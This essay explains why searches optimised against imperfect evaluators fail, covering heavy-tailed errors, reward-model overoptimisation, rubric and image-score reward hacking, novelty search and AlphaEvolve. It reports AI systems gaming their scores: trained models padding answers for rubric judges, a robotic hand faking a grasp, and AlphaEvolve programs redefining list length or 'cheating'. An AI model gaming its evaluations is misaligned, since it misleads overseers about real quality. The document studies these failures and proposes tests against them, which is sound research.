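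### Errors with heavy tails

That reassuring result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. An error has heavy tails if the chance of a very large one falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose one molecule in 100 is good, with a value of 3, and the rest have a value of 0. The next table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed ones, for which the chance of an error above x is 1/x² (and no error is below 1):

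| Score of at least | Share that are good, normal errors | Share that are good, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 14% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2.0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1.1% |

With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold helps at first, but then the share of good molecules falls back towards the original 1%. To score 100, a worthless molecule needs an error of 100, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000. A good one needs an error of 97, which has a chance of 1 in 9,409. Because these chances are so close, a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the molecule is good. With normally distributed errors, scores of 10 are extremely rare, but an error of 7 is more than 100 billion times as likely as an error of 10, so a molecule with such a score would almost certainly be good.

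*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this in general. If the errors are independent of the values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average value of the candidates above a threshold approaches the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and value has no upper limit, the average value above the threshold grows without limit.

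A common safeguard is to penalise a generator for departing from its original behaviour, but this doesn't solve the problem when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. The generator can then raise its average score without limit by very occasionally producing an enormously overrated answer. Its overall behaviour hardly changes, so the penalty stays close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues examined two learned evaluators for text and found that most of the scores looked light-tailed, though the results for one model on random text were ambiguous. They also searched specifically for text with extreme scores and found none high enough to cause the problem, but they could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts. A programmer can rule out heavy tails by limiting the score to a fixed range, as QED does, but a strong search may then reach the top of that range.

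Even light-tailed errors can mislead a strong search if their size depends on the candidate's true value. In an example from the same paper, the evaluator makes large, normally distributed errors on ordinary candidates (those with values between −1 and 1) and none on the rest. Its errors average zero at every value. But an extremely high score almost always belongs to an ordinary candidate with a large error, because candidates whose true value is that high are much rarer. The expected value of the selected candidate therefore can't rise much above 1, however strong the search is.

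### Leaving out something that people value

Even an evaluator that measures everything in its criterion without error can fail if the criterion is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about this under the following assumptions:

- People value several attributes, and more of any one is always better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources.
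- Going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad overall.
- The criterion is fixed. It rises with each attribute it includes, but omits at least one.
- The search continues until the score approaches the highest level possible.

Under the theorem, a search by any method will end below any chosen level of overall value, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

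For example, suppose a program designs flats for a fixed budget, and tenants value both space and quiet. Larger rooms leave less money for thick walls, so the two ratings can add up to at most 4. Ratings can be negative, and 0 is an average flat. Each extra point of space or quiet halves the trouble that it causes the tenants, and each lost point doubles it:

```
trouble = 2^(−space) + 2^(−quiet)
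```

The criterion mentions only space:

| Space (the score) | Quiet | Trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | 4.02 |
| 8 | −4 | 16.00 |

Thinning the walls improves the flats until space and quiet are equal. After that, the search keeps thinning the walls for as long as it can, and the flats get worse. A tester who stopped at the second row would conclude that the criterion worked.

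The theorem doesn't apply if quiet can't fall far. If building regulations required a quiet rating of at least 1, the search would end with 3 points of space and trouble of 0.63, which is better than the first row. The theorem also doesn't apply if the search must keep the omitted attributes at their original levels, because any gain in the score is then a real gain. But keeping them there requires a way to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

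Someone can also change the criterion during the search. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small steps are guaranteed to bring improvement if the criterion contains the attributes that currently matter most and the search doesn't waste resources. In the example, a person would switch the criterion from space to quiet when the search reaches the second row. This only works if the person can revise the criterion faster than the search does damage.

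The assumption that more is always better also excludes many aesthetic features. Listeners may prefer a moderate amount of repetition in a melody, for instance. A search can still go wrong with such features, but this theorem doesn't show that it must.

### Measuring where value starts to fall

Gao and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how far a search can optimise against a learned evaluator before the results get worse. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a learned evaluator with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller evaluators, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices.

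They searched against these smaller evaluators in two ways. In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the evaluator picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes answers with higher scores. They measured search pressure by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of final answers has moved from the model's original one. The gain in gold score followed these formulas:

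```
d = √KL        (for best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n)

best-of-n:               gain = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning:  gain = d × (α − β × ln d)
```

α and β depend on the evaluator. In the example with normal errors, β is zero and α is a little over 0.9, so the value grows almost in proportion to d. If β is positive, the gain eventually peaks and then falls. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best number of answers would be about 1,400, and a search through 60,000 would do slightly worse.

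Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute the initial shortfall in gold score mostly to the regressional form of Goodhart's law. They attribute the later fall mostly to the extremal form, because independent normal errors could not make the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues likewise suggest that the errors depended on the values.

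Larger evaluators had a smaller β, so a search could optimize against them further before gold scores fell. More training data also helped, although evaluators with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty had the same effect on gold scores as stopping early. The main limitation is that the gold evaluator was also a model, so the curves don't include failures caused by differences between its scores and people's judgments.

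Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how many human judgements a search of a given strength needs. In their mathematical model, the true values follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain can never exceed:

```
σ × √( 2 × min( KL, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

M = number of comparisons used to train the evaluator
p = share of possible answers that suit a given request
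```

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. For best-of-n, KL is about ln n − 1, so a tenfold increase in candidates requires at least a tenfold increase in comparisons to keep the data from becoming the limit. Adding comparisons also brings poor returns, since going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter evaluator in place of people, and the peak gain grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest evaluators, ln M fitted the growth about equally well. The theory assumes that someone chooses the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers are good, so asking people about the answers a search finds might require fewer comparisons.

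### Rubrics and image scores under pressure

Experiments with rubrics show that a better judge solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a language model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At each checkpoint, three stronger judges checked the rubric points that the training judge had newly credited. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a more accurate training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

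The more accurate judge still led to worse answers by another measure. When the three stronger judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something and less than 9% to avoiding something, which left conciseness in much the same position as quiet in the example of the flats.

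*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar split. Training on medical rubrics raised a model's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those used in training, but lowered it from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written and the researchers had kept out of training. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case.

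The researchers traced much of this to the weighted sum, in which easy points can make up for missing the crucial one. They grouped the points, gave credit for a group only if the answer met every point in it, and added conditions that cancelled a group's credit. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still below the untrained model's. On writing tasks, however, two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the model trained on the ordinary rubric, so strong search pressure doesn't always do harm. All these verdicts came from language models, and the two judges disagreed sharply on science tasks.

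The effect is easier to see in image generators. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that optimising images for an aesthetic score steadily lowered their scores from two other evaluators trained on human preferences. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on one such preference score, HPS, and got vivid, oversaturated images. With every score the researchers used, the generators also produced duplicated limbs and merged objects.

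They then tested the evaluators on 202 pairs of images. In each pair, people had judged one image to be free of faults and the other to contain such a fault. The faultless image got the higher HPS score in 53% of pairs and the higher aesthetic score in 42%. An evaluator can predict people's preferences among ordinary images and still fail this test, because people rarely have to choose between a good picture and one of a tennis player with three arms.

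### A procedure for testing the criterion

These results suggest testing a criterion with gradually stronger searches:

```
set aside human judgements that nobody uses to build the criterion
edit some candidates without improving them, and check the scores

for n = 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000:
    run many searches, keeping the best of n from each
    have people inspect the winners
    have people compare them with the previous winners,
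        without seeing the scores
    if people don't prefer the new winners:
        go back to the previous n, or add the failures
        to the criterion's examples and start again
```

The held-out judgements should test something different from what the criterion tests, as the physicians' criteria did, because more examples of the same test can repeat the same omission. The judgements also become less reliable with repeated use. If a programmer tries 100 criteria and keeps the one that best matches the held-out judgements, that choice is itself a best-of-100 search, and the chosen criterion will appear to agree with people more than it does.

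Editing candidates and rescoring them is an easy way to test a criterion before any search begins. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made several kinds of change to answers in 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the rubric score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. This test can miss any way of raising the score without improving the answer that the tester doesn't think of.

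People should inspect the top-scoring candidates directly, because a random sample of 100 from 100,000 candidates has only about a 10% chance of containing any of the top 100. Inspection can reveal faults that nobody thought to write down. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a trained generator was asked for a chef's hat behind a snowball, added a person, and still scored highly. But inspection can't reveal every fault. A molecule's toxicity, for example, doesn't show in its drawing. A few low-scoring candidates are also worth inspecting, because the evaluator may have underrated good ones.

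Increasing the pressure in stages shows roughly where the value stops rising, but it can miss rare faults. If the evaluator greatly overrates one candidate in 100,000, a search through 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a candidate. A successful test with best-of-n also may not carry over to evolutionary search or reinforcement learning, which can reach candidates that the original generator would almost never produce.

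When the inspectors find a fault, they can add examples of it to the criterion. Hong and colleagues used about 200 images to build an extra score that penalises malformed objects. Combining it with HPS raised the generator's realism on a benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an evaluator trained on about 5 million pairs of human votes, and its developers still added a penalty for faults they had observed. Such additions don't cover faults that haven't been found yet. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing a rubric's defects before training, which may catch some of them earlier.

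Gao and colleagues use their formula to predict that fresh human judgements in k rounds of reinforcement learning would produce an extra gain of β × d × ln k, assuming α and β stay the same. The extra rounds would reduce the later fall, but not the loss to ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

### Deciding when to stop

The search should stop when people no longer prefer the new winners. A growing gap between the score and human judgement is not by itself a reason to stop. In the example with normal errors, the gap doubles between 10 and 1,000 candidates, but so does the value. If people truly prefer the new winners 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons give a good chance of distinguishing this from 50%.

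When collecting enough human judgements is too expensive, researchers often use a second, stronger model as a judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes using such a model to grade the answers every 20 training steps. Constant leniency in the second judge can't cause its scores to fall while the training judge's scores rise, so a split between them is informative even though neither judge is reliable. But if both judges shared a flaw that the trained model increasingly exploited, both sets of scores would keep rising.

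Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers falls when the rubric is removed. In four training runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the point where scores from the panel of stronger judges peaked. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or nearly the end of every run. The method works only for generators that assign probabilities to their outputs.

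A search can also reach the highest possible score while its results could still improve. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that at one point in training, all eight answers received full marks on the rubric for 41.2% of questions. The rubric then gave no basis for choosing among those answers, even if some only claimed to be correct.

Human judgement is also an imperfect guide to when a search should stop. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. The people comparing its attempts would have seen steady improvement. Reviewers of research ideas may make a similar mistake. In a study by Si and colleagues, experts overrated AI-generated ideas until someone carried them out.

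### Why a better search needs a better criterion

The melody criterion in the first section, which rewards small steps, might work tolerably well for choosing among ten tunes from a songbook, because a composer has already made sure that each is worth singing. With the same criterion, the evolutionary loop produces a plain scale, because the stronger search reaches melodies that the criterion was never adequate to judge.

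This strengthens Boden's claim, because the difficulty of specifying a value depends partly on the search that will use the specification. A better search can expose omissions that did no harm before, so people may have to improve an adequate criterion when they get a faster computer or a more capable generator, even if nobody's values have changed.

How much better the criterion must be depends on its errors. If they are independent and normal, their variance must fall by 60% for the score of the best of 1,000 candidates to be no more inflated than that of the best of 10. Averaging the scores of three judges with independent errors would be enough. If the judges share errors, as AI reviewers partly do, averaging helps less, and it can't account for an attribute that all of them ignore.

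Progress in AI can also improve the evaluator. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the more accurate judge more than halved the fall in overall quality but didn't eliminate it. A more capable generator doesn't always make a criterion stop being useful sooner. When Gao and colleagues replaced a generator of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL. If a criterion captures everything people want, a stronger search doesn't need a better one, apart from closing loopholes in the code that applies it. A test of whether a list is in order nearly meets that condition.

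## Revising the criterion when values change

People change their minds about which paintings are good, though probably not about what a sorted list is. Ernest Meissonier, who painted small, extremely detailed military scenes, was one of the most expensive artists in nineteenth-century France. His reputation collapsed in the decades after his death in 1891, although his paintings had not changed. Claude Monet's reputation rose. In 1874 he exhibited *Impression, Sunrise*, a harbour painted in loose, visible strokes. The critic Louis Leroy wrote a satirical review in which a traditional painter says that even half-made wallpaper is more finished.

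Meissonier suffered from drift, because people came to care less about qualities that they already knew how to judge. Monet offered a new kind of work that the usual criteria couldn't assess. To see why these changes need different remedies, suppose a jury scores paintings only for finish and drawing. The scores here are invented:

| | Finish | Drawing | Total with 70% of the weight on finish | Total with 20% on finish |
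|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed battle scene | 9 | 7 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Plainer portrait | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Monet's harbour | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| A beginner's harbour | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

If taste shifts away from finish, changing the weights is enough to rank the portrait above the battle scene. But no weights can rank Monet's harbour above the beginner's, because both have the same score on every feature. Even a negative weight on finish would raise them equally. Someone has to add a feature, such as how well the colours convey the light at a particular hour, and the jury had little reason to measure that before painters started trying to achieve it.

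People's new judgments can show how a criterion needs to change. If they have reversed their choices between candidates whose feature scores differ, new weights may be enough. If they consistently prefer one of two candidates that score the same on every feature, the criterion is missing a feature.

Drift is fairly easy to monitor by asking similar people to judge the same pairs every year. If the share who prefer the battle scene falls from 70% to 55%, about 160 comparisons in each year give a good chance of detecting the change. A programmer can also give old verdicts less weight when training a learned evaluator, but this leaves less data to learn from. With 1,000 verdicts collected a year and weights that halve every two years, the total will never be worth more than about 3,400 new verdicts. Over short periods there may be little to correct, since Scientific Judge predicted citations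 about as well for papers from 2025 as for those in its main test.

### Papers that became important late

In 1958 the chemists William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a way to make graphite oxide. Citations to their paper rose sharply only around 2007, after physicists had isolated graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms that researchers often make from graphite oxide. Chemists may have valued useful methods just as much in 1958, but this one became more useful later, and nobody could have foreseen that in 1958 by adjusting a criterion.

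Bibliometricians call such papers sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues looked for them among 22 million papers that had at least one citation. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, compare each paper's citations with a straight line from its first year to its best year:

```
B = sum, for t = 0 to m, of  (line(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

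c(t)    = citations in year t after publication
m       = the year with the most citations
line(t) = c(0) + t × (c(m) − c(0)) / m
```

B is called the beauty coefficient. It is high if a paper has few citations for a long time and then many:

| Citations | B |
|---|---|
| None in years 0 to 9, then 20 in year 10 | 90 |
| 2 a year in years 0 to 9, then 20 in year 10 | 40.5 |
| Rising steadily from 0 to 20 in year 10 | 0 |

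The Hummers and Offeman paper scores 10,769, the second-highest value in the data. In a 1935 paper, Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. That paper scores 2,258, and its citations began to rise sharply around 1994. But Niels Bohr had published a reply within months of its appearance, so a paper with few citations hasn't necessarily been overlooked.

Ke and colleagues conclude that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, because B varies continuously and no value separates them from ordinary papers. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls delayed recognition "more or less rare". The two descriptions are compatible because how rare sleeping beauties are depends on the cut-off. A paper with no citations for ten years and then eight in one year has a B of 36, which puts it in the top 1%, while the top 1,000 papers all score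 above 317. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that anyone using B to make a list has to choose the cut-off.

The growth of the literature doesn't explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reassigned citations among physics papers while preserving the order of publication, the highest B was 30. In the real data, one physics paper scored 1,722.

The late recognition often came from people the original field would not have consulted. About 80% of the top 1,000 papers got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated B separately for citations in papers and in patents, and found almost no correlation between the two (0.09). An evaluator trained on one field's judgements could therefore match them and still reject work that another field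 will need.

One response is to keep rejected candidates and score them again when a new use or a new group of judges appears. Storing a theorem takes almost no space, but scoring millions of them again may take a lot of computation, and most will never matter. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding that a paper's chance of becoming widely cited after a long period with few or no citations falls rapidly as that period gets longer. B doesn't help to pick out papers that are still being overlooked, because it can be calculated only from citations they have already received. Ke and colleagues' database contained nearly 13 million other papers with no citations.

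### A person in every round

Another response is to do without a fixed criterion. In interactive evolution, which Karl Sims and William Latham used for their images, a person chooses the parents in every round. If the person's taste changes halfway through, the search follows it without anyone editing a formula. The person can also start to favour something they didn't know was possible when the search began.

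Human attention limits how many candidates this kind of search can cover. Takagi (2001) surveyed about 250 papers in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* and put the usual maximum at 10 or 20 rounds before the user gets tired. Each round must also be small, because images have to fit on a screen and listeners have to remember the sounds they are comparing. With 12 images per round, as in Sims's program, 20 rounds cover 240 images, while the loop in the first section scored more than 400 times as many candidates.

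People's preferences also fluctuate even when they try to be consistent, although Takagi reports simulations in which this did little harm to the search. A more important limitation appeared when researchers asked people to light a computer-generated figure by hand or by interactive evolution. Interactive evolution helped people with little experience but was not significantly useful to experienced designers, who already knew what effect they wanted and could set the lights themselves.

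Sims dealt with fatigue in a 1993 museum exhibit by letting visitors continue where earlier visitors had stopped. Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, applied the same idea on a larger scale. Its users evolve images, publish the ones they like, and can start from any image others have published. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that users spent an average of 20 rounds on a published image, with a median of 11. The average rises to 151 rounds when earlier users' work on the image is included.

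Only 2% of the 763 images in Picbreeder's top-rated category had taken 20 rounds or fewer in total. Secretan and colleagues argue that a single user would have been unlikely to reach the rest. But long histories were normal on the site, and the correlation between an image's total number of rounds and its rating was only 0.09. The extra rounds made the images more complex but not much more popular.

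Most of the top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated. Top-rated images had about four times as many top-rated children as the average image, so ratings were useful for deciding where to start. But deleting everything below the top category would have prevented most of the later top-rated images.

Picbreeder's users never had to state what they valued, but its developers stated part of it by choosing how the program draws images and by requiring at least three ratings, with an average of 3.0 or more, for the top-rated category. The developers also had trouble finding enough people to choose images. The site had over 85,000 visits in its first three years but only slightly more than 500 registered users, and ten of them published over half of the top-rated images, so the collection reflects the taste of a small group more than that of the public. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*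 reports almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years.

### Searching for novelty

A program may not be able to take over from people even after they have shown which images they like. Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, consider whether setting an objective in advance has a hidden drawback. According to *NOVELEAT*, they took images that people had selected on Picbreeder and tried to evolve them again using an automatic search with the originals as its objective. The results were never as sophisticated.

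A likely reason is that the steps towards a good result often don't resemble it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which a score for distance between the fingers would penalise. They call such a score deceptive. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones:

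```
novelty(x) = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours
             in the current population and the archive

repeat:
    children   = new candidates, made by vary(population)
    population = the candidates with the highest novelty
    archive    = archive + children whose novelty is above a threshold
    stop if a child reaches the goal
```

For instance, if k is 2 and the other candidates are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, a candidate at 10 has a novelty of (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5. Its novelty falls as the search finds more candidates nearby, which pushes the search toward other areas.

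Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. The candidates were small neural networks that controlled a robot. The ordinary search scored a robot by how close it ended up to the goal, while novelty search compared the places where robots ended up. Each run of the medium and hard mazes could try up to 250,000 candidates:

| Selection by | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two walls removed |
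|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not reported |

The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, where robots scored well but couldn't get any closer. Selecting for closeness did no better there than selecting at random. Novelty search stopped rewarding the dead ends once a few robots had reached them. In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 candidates on average, compared with 56,334 when selecting for closeness.

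Novelty search's measure of difference is itself a criterion, and Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that it has to suit the problem. When they compared robots only by their closeness to the goal, robots on opposite sides of it could count as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. The maze's walls were also, in effect, part of the evaluation, because they limited the ways in which robots could differ. With two walls removed, a robot could always find somewhere new to stop in the empty space outside.

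Novelty search didn't need a precise measure. It still succeeded when robots in the same square of a coarse grid counted as identical, and when the measure recorded 200 positions along each robot's route instead of one. Telling the search to compare where the robots stop also takes much less knowledge than describing the route through the maze.

A distance measure would be harder to choose for music than for the maze. If the distance between two melodies is the number of notes that differ, random strings of notes are very far apart, and the search will collect noise. OMNI addresses a similar problem by asking a language model which tasks are interesting. A programmer who uses novelty search doesn't have to state what is good, but must still state which differences matter. The maze also had a simple test for success, whereas someone has to look through an archive of melodies to find the good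 ones.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods combine a measure of difference with a score. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, the programmer divides the candidates into cells, and the program keeps the best one in each cell:

```
for each new candidate x:
    cell = kind(x)
    if the cell is empty or score(x) > score(candidate in the cell):
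        put x in the cell
```

A search for melodies might keep one for each combination of ten speed ranges and ten pitch ranges, up to 100 in total. If listeners later come to prefer slow melodies, some are already available.

"Robots that can adapt like animals" (2015), by Antoine Cully and three colleagues, shows how keeping many different solutions can help when circumstances change. They used a search to collect about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. After they damaged one of its legs, the robot tried a few of these gaits and, in less than two minutes, found one that worked. The criterion was still walking speed, but an ordinary search would have kept only the fastest gait for an undamaged robot.

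The programmer specifies the score and the kinds, but not how the kinds compare with each other. This helps when tastes change only if the new taste matches one of the divisions between kinds. Suppose someone in 1870 had sorted paintings by subject and size and kept the most finished one for each combination. Monet's harbour would have lost its place to a smoother harbour of the same size. It would have survived if the paintings had also been sorted by looseness of brushwork, but whoever chose the divisions would have had to suspect that brushwork might matter.

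More divisions protect against more changes of taste, but the number of cells grows rapidly. With ten ranges per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. A search then needs at least a million candidates to fill them, and no person could look at all the results.

### Scores that change with the population

In co-evolution, a candidate's score depends on other candidates that are also evolving. Around 1990 W. Daniel Hillis used this to evolve methods for sorting 16 numbers. The lists that tested the methods evolved too, and a list scored well if many methods failed to sort it. As the methods improved, the tests became harder without Hillis writing new ones. His best method needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best known at the time. When the tests did not evolve, his best method had needed 65.

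Hillis still defined success as a list in the right order. The changing population determined only how hard the test was. This helps greatly when a fixed set of tests would become too easy, but it doesn't track changes in people's values.

Simulations by Gregory Werner and Peter Todd in the 1990s came closer to modeling how taste changes, because the simulated listeners' preferences evolved along with the songs. But nothing kept those preferences close to any real audience's and, as Boden had warned, they could depend only on features the program could detect.

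Lehman and Stanley list three ways co-evolution can also stop making progress: both sides may settle into a mediocre balance, they may cycle without improving, or one side may get so far ahead that the other can no longer learn from it. If every list defeats every sorting method, for example, all the methods score zero and the program has no basis for choosing among them. The programmer saves the work of writing harder tests but has to watch for these failures. A rising score doesn't rule them out, because it only measures candidates against their current opponents.

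### When taste follows the output

All these methods assume that the search doesn't change people's values, but people may come to like what it shows them. Suppose viewers' taste in colour is at 10 on some scale and the images start at 0. In each round, the images move half of the remaining distance towards the viewers' taste, and the taste moves a tenth of it towards the images. They meet at about 8.3. If both move at the same speed, they meet at 5. The viewers end up fully satisfied in both cases, so their approval doesn't show how far their taste moved.

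There is little direct evidence from automated searches. Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008), in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation*, used interactive evolution to develop a robot's behaviour and found that preferences "easily change in interaction". This shows that preferences can change during a search, but not that they shift towards what the search produces. On Picbreeder, an average of 1.09 users started new work from each top-rated image, compared with 0.27 for all images. But the site displayed top-rated images on its front page, so the difference could come from their quality or from how often people saw them.

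Psychologists have better evidence that exposure affects taste in art. In "Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure" (2003), James Cutting showed students pairs of Impressionist paintings. The students tended to prefer the painting that appeared more often in books. In another class, he repeatedly showed students the rarer paintings during the term without comment, and the preference disappeared.

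But exposure doesn't always improve people's opinions. In "Mere Exposure to Bad Art" (2013), Aaron Meskin and three colleagues repeated the method with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a commercially successful painter whom critics despised. The more often students had seen his paintings, the less they liked them. Exposure did not have the same effect on their opinion of paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais. If this result generalizes, repeated viewing can sometimes reveal weaknesses that people miss at first, and people who have seen a lot of a search's output may be better judges of it.

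A shift in taste is therefore not necessarily a fault in the process. For Boden, a successful program even persuades people who disliked its ideas at first. But developers who revise a criterion using only regular users' judgments can't tell whether the search has improved or the users have adapted to it.

The developers could check by showing the same images to people who have never seen the program's work. If 70% of regular users prefer the latest images to the earliest ones, but only 50% of newcomers do, the regular users' experience probably explains the difference. To test whether familiarity alone is responsible, the developers could repeatedly show another group images that the program made without selection. If that group comes to like those images just as much, familiarity is enough to explain the preference. Both checks get harder if the program becomes popular, because fewer people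 will be new to its style.

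## Comparing the work of evaluation with the work of search

Surveying newcomers, inspecting winners and revising weights take people's time, as does building a search. When one team does both, it is hard to tell which took more time. The comparison is easier in projects that start with a ready-made search, because their users can concentrate on the remaining work.

One such search is AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to vary its candidates. The candidates are programs, and the user supplies three things:

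- a problem statement in ordinary language, which becomes part of the model's prompt
- an initial program, usually a naive solution for the model to improve
- an evaluation function, which runs every new program and returns its scores

The first two shape the generator, and the third is the evaluator. AlphaEvolve can change the program but not the evaluation function.

Sometimes the evaluation function is short and complete. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, gives the example of packing equal circles into a square so that they are as large as possible:

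```
score(centres):
    wall = shortest distance from any centre to a side of the square
    gap  = shortest distance between any two centres
    return the smaller of wall and gap / 2
```

A packing of equal circles in a square can be scored by the largest radius the circles can have, given their centres, without overlapping or crossing the square's sides. This score fully defines what makes a packing good. In a square with sides of length 1, two circles centred at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75) score 0.25, because the sides limit their radius. Moving the centres to about (0.293, 0.293) and (0.707, 0.707) raises the score to about 0.293, the best possible for two circles.

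### What mathematicians had to revise

Most research problems need more than that. For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians chose their own problems and ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 210 each. All eight authors work at Google DeepMind, which develops AlphaEvolve, and the study evaluates an interface they built for it. They had a reason to find the interface useful, though many of the failures they report reflect badly on the system.

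Before this study, the team had watched experts inside the company use AlphaEvolve and noticed three common problems. Users had a clear mathematical aim but left out constraints they noticed only when they saw results. Some stated a problem correctly but in a form that gave the search little to guide it. Some scores rose without real progress, for instance because a program returned an unexpected type of data that the evaluation function mishandled.

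The outside mathematicians had similar trouble. One reported a program that defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Another said that runs that seemed to be going well were often cheating.

In one exchange, a participant wanted to cut all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. AlphaEvolve easily found a basic solution but then had no sign of whether its next attempts were getting closer to a better one. The team suggested giving credit for near misses, with a high penalty for each edge missed. Here is how the size of the penalty matters, with invented numbers:

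| | Cuts | Edges missed | Cuts + 0.2 per missed edge | Cuts + 2 per missed edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 9.0 | 45.0 |

Lower totals are better. A score that accepts only complete solutions rates B and C as equally useless, while both formulas rate B as closer to a solution. With the low penalty, B scores better than A, even though only A solves the problem. The participant also warned that cutting 99% of the edges might be a very different task from cutting all of them, in which case improving B might never produce a complete solution.

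The participant knew from the start what counted as a solution. The extra work went into guiding the search, and a better search might have needed less guidance. So some of the effort people put into evaluation functions makes up for weaknesses in the generator.

In other cases the goal itself changed. Bäuerle and colleagues use "intentmaking" for the way users work out what they want by seeing what the system does with their first attempt. Most participants typed a short description, let an assistant draft the experiment, and expected to correct it. They often ran short experiments before committing to one that would take days. Some let a run continue after it had found a good solution, to see whether a simpler one would appear. One participant couldn't tell whether a high-scoring result was a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy. These users also valued simplicity and reusable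 ideas, which their scores didn't measure.

The 2,300 experiments cover many different problems, and users changed the problem statement and the initial program between runs as well as the criteria, so the total is not a count of revised criteria.

### Revising a test eleven times

Bérczi (2026) documents one project in more detail in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*. The paper isn't independent evidence, because Bäuerle and colleagues cite it as one of the results of their study.

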